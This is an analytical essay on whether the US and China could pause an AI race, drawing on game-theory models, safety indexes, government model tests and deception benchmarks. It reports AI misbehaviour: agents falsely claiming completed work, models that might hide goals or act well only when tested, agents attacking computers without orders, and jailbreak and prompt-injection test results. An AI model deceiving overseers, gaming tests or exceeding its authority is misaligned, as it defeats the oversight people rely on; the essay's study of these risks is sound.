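Other researchers have modelled whether two states could agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each state a choice between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, combines hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser and how quickly winning brings military power. Catastrophe is worth −C rather than 0, where C is the harm from losing control, a separate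 quantity that can be larger than 1.

W is similar to enmity but measured on a different scale. Rescaling so that catastrophe is worth 0 and one's own safe victory is worth 1 gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). Suppose the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, C is 1 and enmity is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, C is 4 and enmity is 0.2. A person can therefore believe that the loser would get nothing and still think that losing the race is much better than catastrophe.

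With this conversion, persons A, B and C can go into the model. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model), Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that neither would break a mutual pause if enmity is below about 0.39. Two governments that thought like A, with an enmity of 0.73, would race. Two that thought like B or C could pause, though only just, and only if each trusted the other to do the same. A state would pause while its rival raced on only if enmity were below about 0.10. These thresholds depend on the assumed 15 percent and on how evenly matched the states are, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates. But in the model, changing one prediction about the rival's politics, like the one that separates A from B, can be enough to make an agreement possible.

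Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND. The first country to build AGI receives a larger payoff than the second, and if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger. When the gap between the payoffs is large compared with that loss, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When the gap is small enough, restraint by both countries and a race are both stable outcomes. Both countries in the model have the same beliefs about the payoffs and the loss. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is an important one here because people within a single country disagree as much as A and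 B do.

### Does a pause mean that nobody builds it?

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, even if both hold back. Roussel and colleagues also assume that one state wins after both pause, though more safely. Under these assumptions, the fear of a rival's victory never goes away, and a strong enough fear can break any agreement.

The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, instead assumes that if both sides pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. A state considering breaking the agreement has to compare that 0 with building AI alone, which will end in either victory or doom. The rival has stopped and can't win, so how bad its victory would be doesn't affect the calculation. If doom is as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause holds once the chance of doom is above 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad,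 the threshold falls to 10 percent.

A pause that only delays AI would leave each state worrying about who wins in the end. If the pause stops AI for good, fear of the rival matters only to the extent that the rival might cheat. That fear can still matter a great deal, because a state that keeps its promise while its rival cheats may end up under the rival's rule, and the post concedes that verification is the hard part.

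Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes close to the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous catastrophe would not slow a race already under way. He assumes that the country that comes second gets a payoff of about zero, because the winner would have decisive dominance, and that the rival will go ahead if the home state waits. A catastrophe would then hit both countries whoever caused it, so the home state expects the same loss from it whether it deploys or waits, and that loss does not affect its choice. Tan calls the resulting conditions, in which rational players deploy AI despite expecting a loss, the "suicide region".

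The algebra depends on some of the disputed predictions. If the home state's waiting would make the rival more careful, the cost no longer cancels. It is also not obvious that a losing country would be left with nothing. Tan shows that an agreement to share enough of the winner's gains would close the suicide region, so the prediction about sharing is one of the most important in his model.

### A simulation of racing and not racing

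In 2024, a pseudonymous forum writer built a Monte Carlo model of the whole decision. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range, repeats this many thousands of times, and averages the results. The writer chose the ranges by judgment, so the model illustrates how such a decision works but is not evidence about which choice is right.

The United States can race China to transformative AI or leave the field to it. Extinction is worth 0. The value 1 goes to a future in which an international consortium builds the AI without hurry, and not, as in the race models, to a victory by one's own side. On average, the writer's inputs were:

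| Outcome | Chance of doom | Value if the AI works | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China builds AI without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |

Racing came out at 0.754 and not racing at 0.722, which surprised the writer. The difference is small compared with the spread of the individual results, whose standard deviation was about 0.35 with a race and 0.40 without one.

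Small changes in the inputs also reverse the ranking. If the chance of doom under China without a race were about 11 percent instead of 15, not racing would be as good as racing, and below 11 percent it would be better. The same happens if the value of China's success without a race is about 0.89 instead of 0.85. Nobody can estimate either quantity precisely enough to rule out such a change.

The chance of doom is a prediction, but the 0.85, like enmity, mixes prediction with value judgment. The writer arrived at it partly by predicting that China would have more time for moral reflection without a race, and more chance to consult its people and to undo a seizure of power. But the writer also judged that daily life for an average Chinese citizen was not that bad, and thought it might matter little in the very long run which country had come first. If a critic chose 0.6 instead, the number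 wouldn't show which of these points the critic disputed.

The writer admitted a flaw in how the model decides who wins. It draws a completion date for each country separately, and the country with the earlier date wins. But much of the uncertainty about dates concerns the technology itself, such as how much computing power it will take, and this should be the same for both countries. The model can instead treat AI as easy to build for the United States and hard for China in the same draw. The gaps between the two dates are therefore much larger than a real lead would be, so the one-year head start that the writer gave the United States hardly matters. The averages imply that the United States wins only about 53 percent of the races. If it won 80 percent, racing would be worth 0.812, and the chance of doom if China built AI without a race would have to fall below 5 percent to reverse the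 ranking.

Another correction instead favors not racing. The writer had chosen the chances of doom to suit a typical reader, and later gave personal estimates of about 60 percent, mostly for worlds with a race, and 45 percent without one. With those figures and everything else unchanged, not racing scores about 0.47 and racing about 0.35.

The model also includes a third choice, in which the United States tries to persuade China to join the consortium instead of racing or sitting back. Persuasion is worth 0.748 if it has a 10 percent chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 if it has a 20 percent chance. It equals racing in value at about 12 percent.

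## Would the rival's AI be under control?

The forum writer who simulated the race put the chance of doom at 10 percent if the United States won and 20 percent if China did. Many people likewise predict, without giving numbers, that humanity is more likely to lose control of AI if the rival state leads in developing it than if the home state does. This is a factual claim, which people could accept or reject whatever they think of the Chinese Communist Party.

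### Only the difference matters

The choice between leaders depends on the difference between the two countries' chances of losing control of their AI, so the rival's chance (d in the earlier formula) means little on its own.

The difference between the two countries' chances of losing control of their AI depends partly on how hard alignment is. Suppose one country's developers are careful and the other's are careless. If alignment is easy, the careful developers might have a 1 percent chance of losing control and the careless ones 3 percent. If it is nearly impossible, the chances might be 97 and 99 percent. In both cases, it hardly matters who leads. The chances could be as different as 20 and 50 percent only if alignment is hard enough to require care but not so hard that care rarely helps. These figures are invented, but someone who thought the three cases equally likely would expect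 a gap of about 11 points, much less than the 30 they might infer from comparing the two countries' safety work.

The gap also shrinks if both countries build powerful AI at nearly the same time. If American systems had a 10 percent chance of escaping control and Chinese systems had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one would escape would be 28 percent, whichever came first. The order matters only if the leader uses its head start to reduce the danger, for example by making its own AI safer or defending against the other side's.

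### Why a Chinese lead might be more dangerous

One argument is that fewer people in China work on the problem. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems and identified 11 key research groups. The field was small but growing, and the count is now more than two years old. The number of papers is also an imperfect measure, because a Chinese company can use safety techniques that American companies have published, though it can't as easily acquire the experience of the people who made those techniques work.

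Chinese companies have also published less about their own testing. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The laboratories may have run tests they haven't published, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations rather than as a research priority of their own.

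The remaining argument is about time, and it doesn't assume that Chinese developers are careless. The United States is ahead, so if China took the lead, American companies would probably be close behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). A country that had just overtaken its rival couldn't stop for half a year to fix a problem without losing its lead. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and make both governments reluctant to regulate them.

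This seems the best of the three arguments, but it supports a conclusion about narrow leads rather than about China. An American company that had just overtaken a Chinese one would be under the same pressure. A wide American lead would help only if Americans used some of the extra time to work on safety. The main method of widening the lead is restricting China's access to chips, and several people told Asia Society that the restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. Export controls were their main grievance, so they had an interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible.

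### The Party's fear of losing power

The best-known argument on the other side starts from a trait people dislike in the Chinese government, its preoccupation with keeping power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, made the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, the Party is very afraid that someone, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to take its power, so it wants a way to stop everything. Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he believes oversees AI, who said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were.

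Shih expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop an AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. If Shih is right, the Party's obsession with its own survival gives everyone else some protection against an AI that might overthrow the Party. Critics of the Party should find this argument easier to accept than its supporters do.

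One problem with relying on this protection is that an AI with goals of its own might hide them. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, Shih's example was an AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could stop it. Censors would recognize such a public failure at once. But an AI that hid its goals might never produce a forbidden sentence, so the people watching DeepSeek for subversive content could fail to notice that a system was dangerous.

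The fear Shih describes is also mostly of people who might use AI against the Party. It gives the Party a strong reason to want obedient AI, but not the technical knowledge to build it. American presidents and chief executives would also lose their power to an uncontrolled AI, so the motive distinguishes the two countries only if China's leaders would notice the danger earlier or act on it faster.

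An authoritarian government might act faster on signs of misalignment, but it is doubtful that it would notice them earlier, because its officials often have reason to hide bad news from their superiors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new coronavirus. An engineer who found signs of misalignment in a project of national importance might remember that and stay quiet. American employees can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, though they sometimes suffer for it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also urged the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up a whistleblower policy.

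Some evidence suggests that fear of AI itself has reached the top of the Party. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that self-improving AI could escape control. But Shih told Patel that the Party would also invest heavily in AI and give DeepSeek as much help as it could. The leadership seems to want both to limit AI's risks and to develop it quickly, and nobody outside the leadership knows which it would put first in an emergency.

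### Who could stop a dangerous project

A related argument is that the Chinese state can order a company to stop, but the American government can too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its public release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Like Shih's example of Falun Gong, this case shows a government acting quickly on a danger it already cared about, and a government may not see loss of control as that kind of danger.

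Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a single office that would know when to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes at least eight American bodies that could contribute, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for decisions about releasing them. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces.

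Some people also expect China to have fewer developers, and so less of a race at home. Fewer teams mean less danger in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the threat from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The government might one day merge them, which would end the competition among them. But a merger would also leave no other Chinese company to catch the merged project's mistakes, and the race with the United States would continue.

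### Rules on frontier risk

China has written a lot about the dangers of advanced AI, but most of it is not binding. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) sorts risks and suggests countermeasures. China Daily reported that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law promises better monitoring of AI risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* calls it mainly a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

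Some official or nearly official proposals go further. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator, proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, called CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s, and to years of work by people who wanted the government to take up the subject.

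Chinese authorities can also respond quickly to a specific product. After concern spread about OpenClaw, a program that lets AI act on a user's computer, the national cybersecurity response center issued guidance for users, businesses and developers. A standards committee drafted rules for installing, using and removing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These measures are useful for the AI agents that exist now, but they don't show that anyone could control a system much more capable than its overseers.

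Asia Society found that in practice Chinese regulators still focus on whether AI produces content the state forbids, and much less on catastrophic misuse or AI beyond effective human control. The United States leaves more to companies and individual states. The Future of Life Institute uses laws in California, New York and Illinois as a baseline for what frontier developers must do. It is hard to say which country is ahead on regulation, because China's regulators have more power but mostly use it to control content.

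### How the companies compare

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index provides the clearest comparison of company practice. Seven reviewers, one based in Beijing, graded nine companies using evidence the institute collected. An overall score of 4 corresponds to an A, and a 2 to a C.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
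|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, so someone who cares about control has reason to ask which American company would lead before asking which country would. In existential safety, the category most relevant to loss of control, the highest grade is a D+, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

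The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered its survey. A company that tested its models carefully and told nobody would get a bad grade. The gap in scores is therefore good evidence of a gap in openness, but weaker evidence of a gap in safety. Openness still helps somewhat with control, because outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can see.

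The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Several industry leaders now say they would support a pause, but only if companies in the United States and China all stopped together under terms everyone could verify. The race models predict this behavior, and it means that fear of a rival's careless AI can make the home state's AI less safe.

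A reader in Beijing could use the same record to argue that an American lead is dangerous. That reader could point to several well-funded companies racing one another, the safety pledges they withdrew when those became inconvenient, and the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. The American companies' better grades only partly answer this argument.

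### What the government tests measured

CAISI has tested several Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and it warned about censorship. In a widely cited result reported by Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent.

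Results for later models are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, in which the testers stated no malicious intent. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did and less often than other Chinese models.

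CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2. The testers had it work as an office assistant and hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it handled. For each model tested, they used the best of 31 public attacks. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It held out longer against CAISI's own automated attacks than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

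That difference in how companies release their models explains part of the gap. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for the public. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including an American one, can strip out its safeguards.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off some of the American models'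 safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test compares the hacking abilities of the two countries' models but not their safeguards.

GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, averaged 11 steps on the same network. The newer model was better at hacking, and neither model's safeguards stopped it from trying to build attacks on software.

Nearly all these tests measure misuse, where a model is dangerous because it readily helps anyone who asks, including criminals. Loss of control is a different problem, because a model that refuses every criminal might still pursue goals of its own. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. The 94 percent figure for DeepSeek therefore supports the claim that its developers took few precautions in 2025,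 but it is weak evidence that a more powerful DeepSeek model would escape their control.

### Does censorship teach AI to deceive?

Chinese developers have to train their models to follow the state's limits on political speech. Some people fear that this makes the models better at deceiving. If training rewards a model for denying what it has learned or evading questions about it, the habit might carry over to other subjects, and a future model might use it to hide its own goals from its developers.

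Censorship and deception aren't the same, however. A model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 is refusing openly, as an American model does when someone asks how to make nerve gas. It deceives only if it gives an answer that conflicts with what it has learned. All developers train their models to withhold something, so the hypothesis requires Chinese training to reward false answers, and not just refusals, more than American training does.

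Recent tests don't show Chinese models deceiving more often than American ones, which we would expect if the hypothesis were true. In *Four Bridges* (2026), models played a game with other agents, 49 times each in the basic version. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was deceptive in 78 percent of its runs, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were deceptive in 90, 49 and 6 percent of theirs. Chinese censorship doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's 90 and 6 percent.

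Tests of practical work give similarly scattered results. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models software tasks without adding any reward or pressure to deceive. American models had both the lowest and highest rates of what it calls active deception, with 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 91 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate of passive deception was zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, but it was also 44 percent for GPT-5.5, despite that model's low rate of active deception.

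*AgentDecept* (2026) put models under pressure while they used software tools to complete tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rarely did, and Claude Opus 5 had no clear case of deception. In one task, a Z.ai model had to return goods to Amazon. The system recorded only errors, but the model produced return numbers as if it had succeeded. Most of the deception in this test consisted of similar false reports of completed work, which seem to have little to do with political censorship.

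Changing the task can change which model appears more deceptive. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model labelled OSS, apparently OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, gave deceptive answers to about 11 percent of one set of questions, compared with 56 percent for a GLM model. On another set, the rates were 99 percent for OSS and 93 percent for GLM. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models with and without inducements to deceive. The inducements increased deception in every model and changed how some of them ranked. A single deception rate for a model, or for a country's models, therefore means very little unless one knows the task.

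If an AI were hiding its goals, its skill at deception would matter more than how often it deceives. *LieCraft*, by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, measures that skill with a multiplayer game. Among the older models tested, Claude 3.7 reportedly deceived best, followed by GPT-4o and then the Chinese models. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but more capable models may just be better at everything, including deception.

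These comparisons cannot settle the matter, because Chinese and American models differ in their data, size and training as well as in censorship. A proper experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one to follow the state's line, and test both on subjects unrelated to politics. Many laboratories could do this with open-weight models. The hypothesis may be true, but the evidence so far gives little reason to believe it.

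### From today's models to far stronger ones

The AI that people fear losing control of would be much more capable than any of the models in these tests. A more capable system may recognize a test and behave well only during it, so a low deception rate could become less reassuring as models improve. The rates also change too quickly to be strong evidence about a country. The three versions of GPT-5.6 came from one company, but their rates differed so much that testing only one would have given a very wrong picture of the others.

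Company practice is probably a better guide, since habits of testing and disclosure last longer than any one model. But practice may depend on a company's place in the race, and Chinese companies have so far been observed only as followers. A laboratory several months behind the frontier can release a model knowing that the public has already used stronger American ones without catastrophe. If it took the lead, it would lose that reassurance and might become more careful, or it might carry on as before and face new dangers with less experience of looking for them.

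The evidence suggests that control is somewhat more likely to fail under a Chinese lead than under one held by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It doesn't support the same confidence in a lead held by xAI. It also doesn't support a large difference, such as the doubling of risk in the forum writer's simulation, because the reviewers judged the American companies' methods for controlling much stronger systems to be inadequate. If those methods fail, the companies might learn of the danger from their better testing, but that would prevent a disaster only if they were willing to stop.

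## Would winning let the rival dominate other countries?

A rival that kept its AI under control would dominate other countries only if it turned its lead in AI into power over them and then chose to use that power. Bessent assumed both when he said that a Chinese victory would leave no day after tomorrow. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Someone who gives China a 40 percent chance of gaining the power to dominate, and a 50 percent chance of using that power if it gains it, should put the chance of domination at 20 percent.

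### From a lead to dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out the usual argument that winning would let a country dominate others, then argue against it. On this argument, AGI could do nearly all intellectual work, so the first country to build it could run many copies at once to improve AI, which would widen its lead. Other copies would speed up science, engineering and business until the country was far richer and more technically advanced than its competitors. It would then use its wealth and technology to build weapons that nobody could resist.

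AI agents already do crucial work in building new AI systems, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the first step has arguably begun. How far the process will go is less certain. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but is "not a given".

People who think winning would let the rival dominate other countries often cite the Industrial Revolution. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes how steam engines and mechanized looms enabled Britain to spread its law, language and institutions around the world. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) points out that early adopters of industrial technology became much more powerful. But Britain took generations to build its advantage, and even at the height of its power it couldn't rule France or Germany. An AI lead would have to be larger than Britain's,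 or grow much faster, to let the rival dominate other great powers.

### How large a lead, and for how long

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. To overpower its competitors, a country may need to be at level 30 while they are at level 15, though people who expect dominance seem to assume that at some level, a one-level lead would be enough. If the larger lead is needed, a lead of a few months, which is all that either country has had recently, would bring prestige and profit but not dominance.

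Whether a small lead would grow into a large one is partly a question of economics. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader and a follower whose AI can replace human workers. A lead can widen even if AI doesn't improve itself, because using AI teaches a country how to make it better, and better AI gets more use. When computing hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if

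βρ > λ₁λ₂

where β is how much a country learns from using its AI, ρ is how much improvements increase its use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the leader's advantages in technology and in use fade.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these and other quantities. In about 20 percent, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could adjust, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows the real values. They also depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the rate at which a technological lead feeds on itself. Sytsma drew this rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight simulations assumed that a lead would reinforce itself. This group produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The model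 is therefore good evidence that an intelligence explosion could make a lead permanent, but not that one is likely.

The follower can also distill the leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could withstand a determined attack by a leading state. In 2025 the big AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. A follower that couldn't steal enough might sabotage the leader's data centers or even bomb them. Many of the people who developed nuclear weapons expected America's monopoly on them to be an enduring advantage, but as Drexel recalls, it lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it.

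But a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. America has much more computing power than China, so if either country stole the other's best model, America could run far more copies of it. A lasting Chinese lead is therefore harder to imagine than a lasting American one, at least until China makes many more advanced chips.

An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for theft and sabotage to work in time. But the faster AI improves, the less time its developers have to make sure they can control it, and a state that lost control of its AI wouldn't dominate other countries. According to Bauschard, Amodei forgets this when he warns that AI may escape human control and then assumes it would obey Beijing. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei only describes what would happen if Chinese projects kept control of their AI.

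### Factories, energy and armies

Even with a brilliant design for a drone, someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, supply the energy and train the units that will use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to mass-produce them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* considers how the United States or China might lose power, as well as gain it, as AGI arrives.

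This objection applies less to China than to the United States. China is the world's largest manufacturer and makes most small drones, so it could probably turn a lead in AI into weapons faster than America could. Karl Mueller, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first because they expect to be better at using it. China would find a lead in models harder to sustain than the United States would, but it might also need a smaller lead.

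### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most important objection in another chapter of the same volume. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and an economy far less than a hundredth the size. Yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and American pressure has not stopped it from building more. So even the 100-fold economic gap in Sytsma's simulations would not by itself let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed follower.

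Fearon compares a conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its independence were at stake.

The country leading in AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stopping nearly all of them from arriving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might help with the first. It could find submarines and hidden missiles by analyzing intelligence, and fast autonomous weapons could then attack them and their command systems. Fearon replies that the defender has many countermeasures, such as deploying decoys, moving its launchers, and disconnecting its command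 systems from outside networks. A country worried that AI would expose its missile submarines in the ocean could keep them in a large lake. If missile defense became perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Thousands of steps in the strike would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test, so the attacker's leaders couldn't know how likely the attack was to succeed, even with a very capable AI.

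Rendall and colleagues are less confident about guessing the limits of superintelligence. They compare people who attempt it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. But he argues that if we imagine any power that physics allows, racing to get it makes little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. His argument is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't rule out such an AI.

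Fearon's argument also applies to only some countries. He accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a state that has them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. His example is Taiwan, where China might use AI to target American forces at the start of an invasion. Amodei's claim that China could "militarily dominate democracies" is therefore plausible for Taiwan but much less so for the United States, Britain or France. Japan, South Korea and Australia are in between. They have no nuclear weapons, and their safety would depend on whether China believed Americans would risk their own cities to defend them.

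### What China would do with the power

The Chinese government says that it will never seek hegemony or expansion. It also says that Taiwan belongs to China and refuses to rule out taking the island by force. It claims most of the South China Sea, ignored a 2016 ruling by a tribunal in The Hague that rejected the legal basis for much of this claim, and has built runways and missile sites on artificial islands there. Chinese and Indian soldiers have fought over their disputed border, including in a 2020 clash that killed at least 24 of them. But China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

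People who fear a Chinese victory infer from this record that China presses its claims harder as it grows stronger. It built the artificial islands only once it had a navy that could protect them, and they think a China with a decisive advantage in AI might press every claim it has. Critics point out that the claims are old, and that some predate communist rule (the Republic of China published a map of its claims in the South China Sea in 1947). The claims concern places near China that the government considers its own, and China hasn't tried to conquer distant countries. Triolo, who criticizes American policy in The Cairo Review, adds that a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry about China in particular around 2021 and 2022.

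China's record better supports the prediction that a much stronger China would take control of Taiwan than the prediction that it would try to rule the world. But American power has constrained China throughout the period that record covers, so we can't tell how much of China's restraint is a preference and how much is prudence, which a decisive advantage would make unnecessary.

Technology exports are a milder form of influence. Drexel reports that China exports "smart city" surveillance systems to poorer countries, along with cheap AI models that follow the Party's line, and he worries that this will spread authoritarian norms. It could well do so, but the governments buying these systems mostly want them, so this is a different problem from a foreign power imposing its will. China also doesn't need to win to export this technology, because a country in second place can still sell plenty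 of adequate AI.

### What the United States would do with it

Americans sometimes describe their own aims in terms that would alarm them if Beijing used them. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) states its objective as ensuring "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency", apparently meaning the presidential term in which AGI would arrive. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator whom Drexel quotes, wants to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Dominating a technology doesn't have to mean dominating other countries, and values can spread without force, but Americans would probably read the same statements less charitably in a Chinese memo.

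America's record is more informative than China's because the United States has twice been without an equal. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs for most of that time. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had by far the strongest armed forces. It didn't annex other countries, and many chose to join its alliances. But it invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council approval and overthrew its government. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to an ally.

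This record gives most democracies a reason to fear an American victory less than a Chinese one, but it doesn't offer the same reassurance to readers in Beijing or Tehran.

### Why behavior says little about intentions

A security dilemma makes it difficult for each government to learn what the other wants by watching what it does. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and when the second state responds, the first feels threatened. Fearon gives an example from nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defenses, and Russia, worried about its ability to retaliate, worked on weapons that could get around those defenses, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. An American who ignored the withdrawal could take Poseidon for a sign of aggression.

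Defensive and offensive uses of AI are especially hard to tell apart. The same system can find flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them, or in another country's so that hackers can exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so the two sides may reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. The United States restricts chip exports to keep a military advantage, which China's government sees as an attempt to hold the country down. China then hurries to make its own chips, which some people in Washington see as preparation for dominance.

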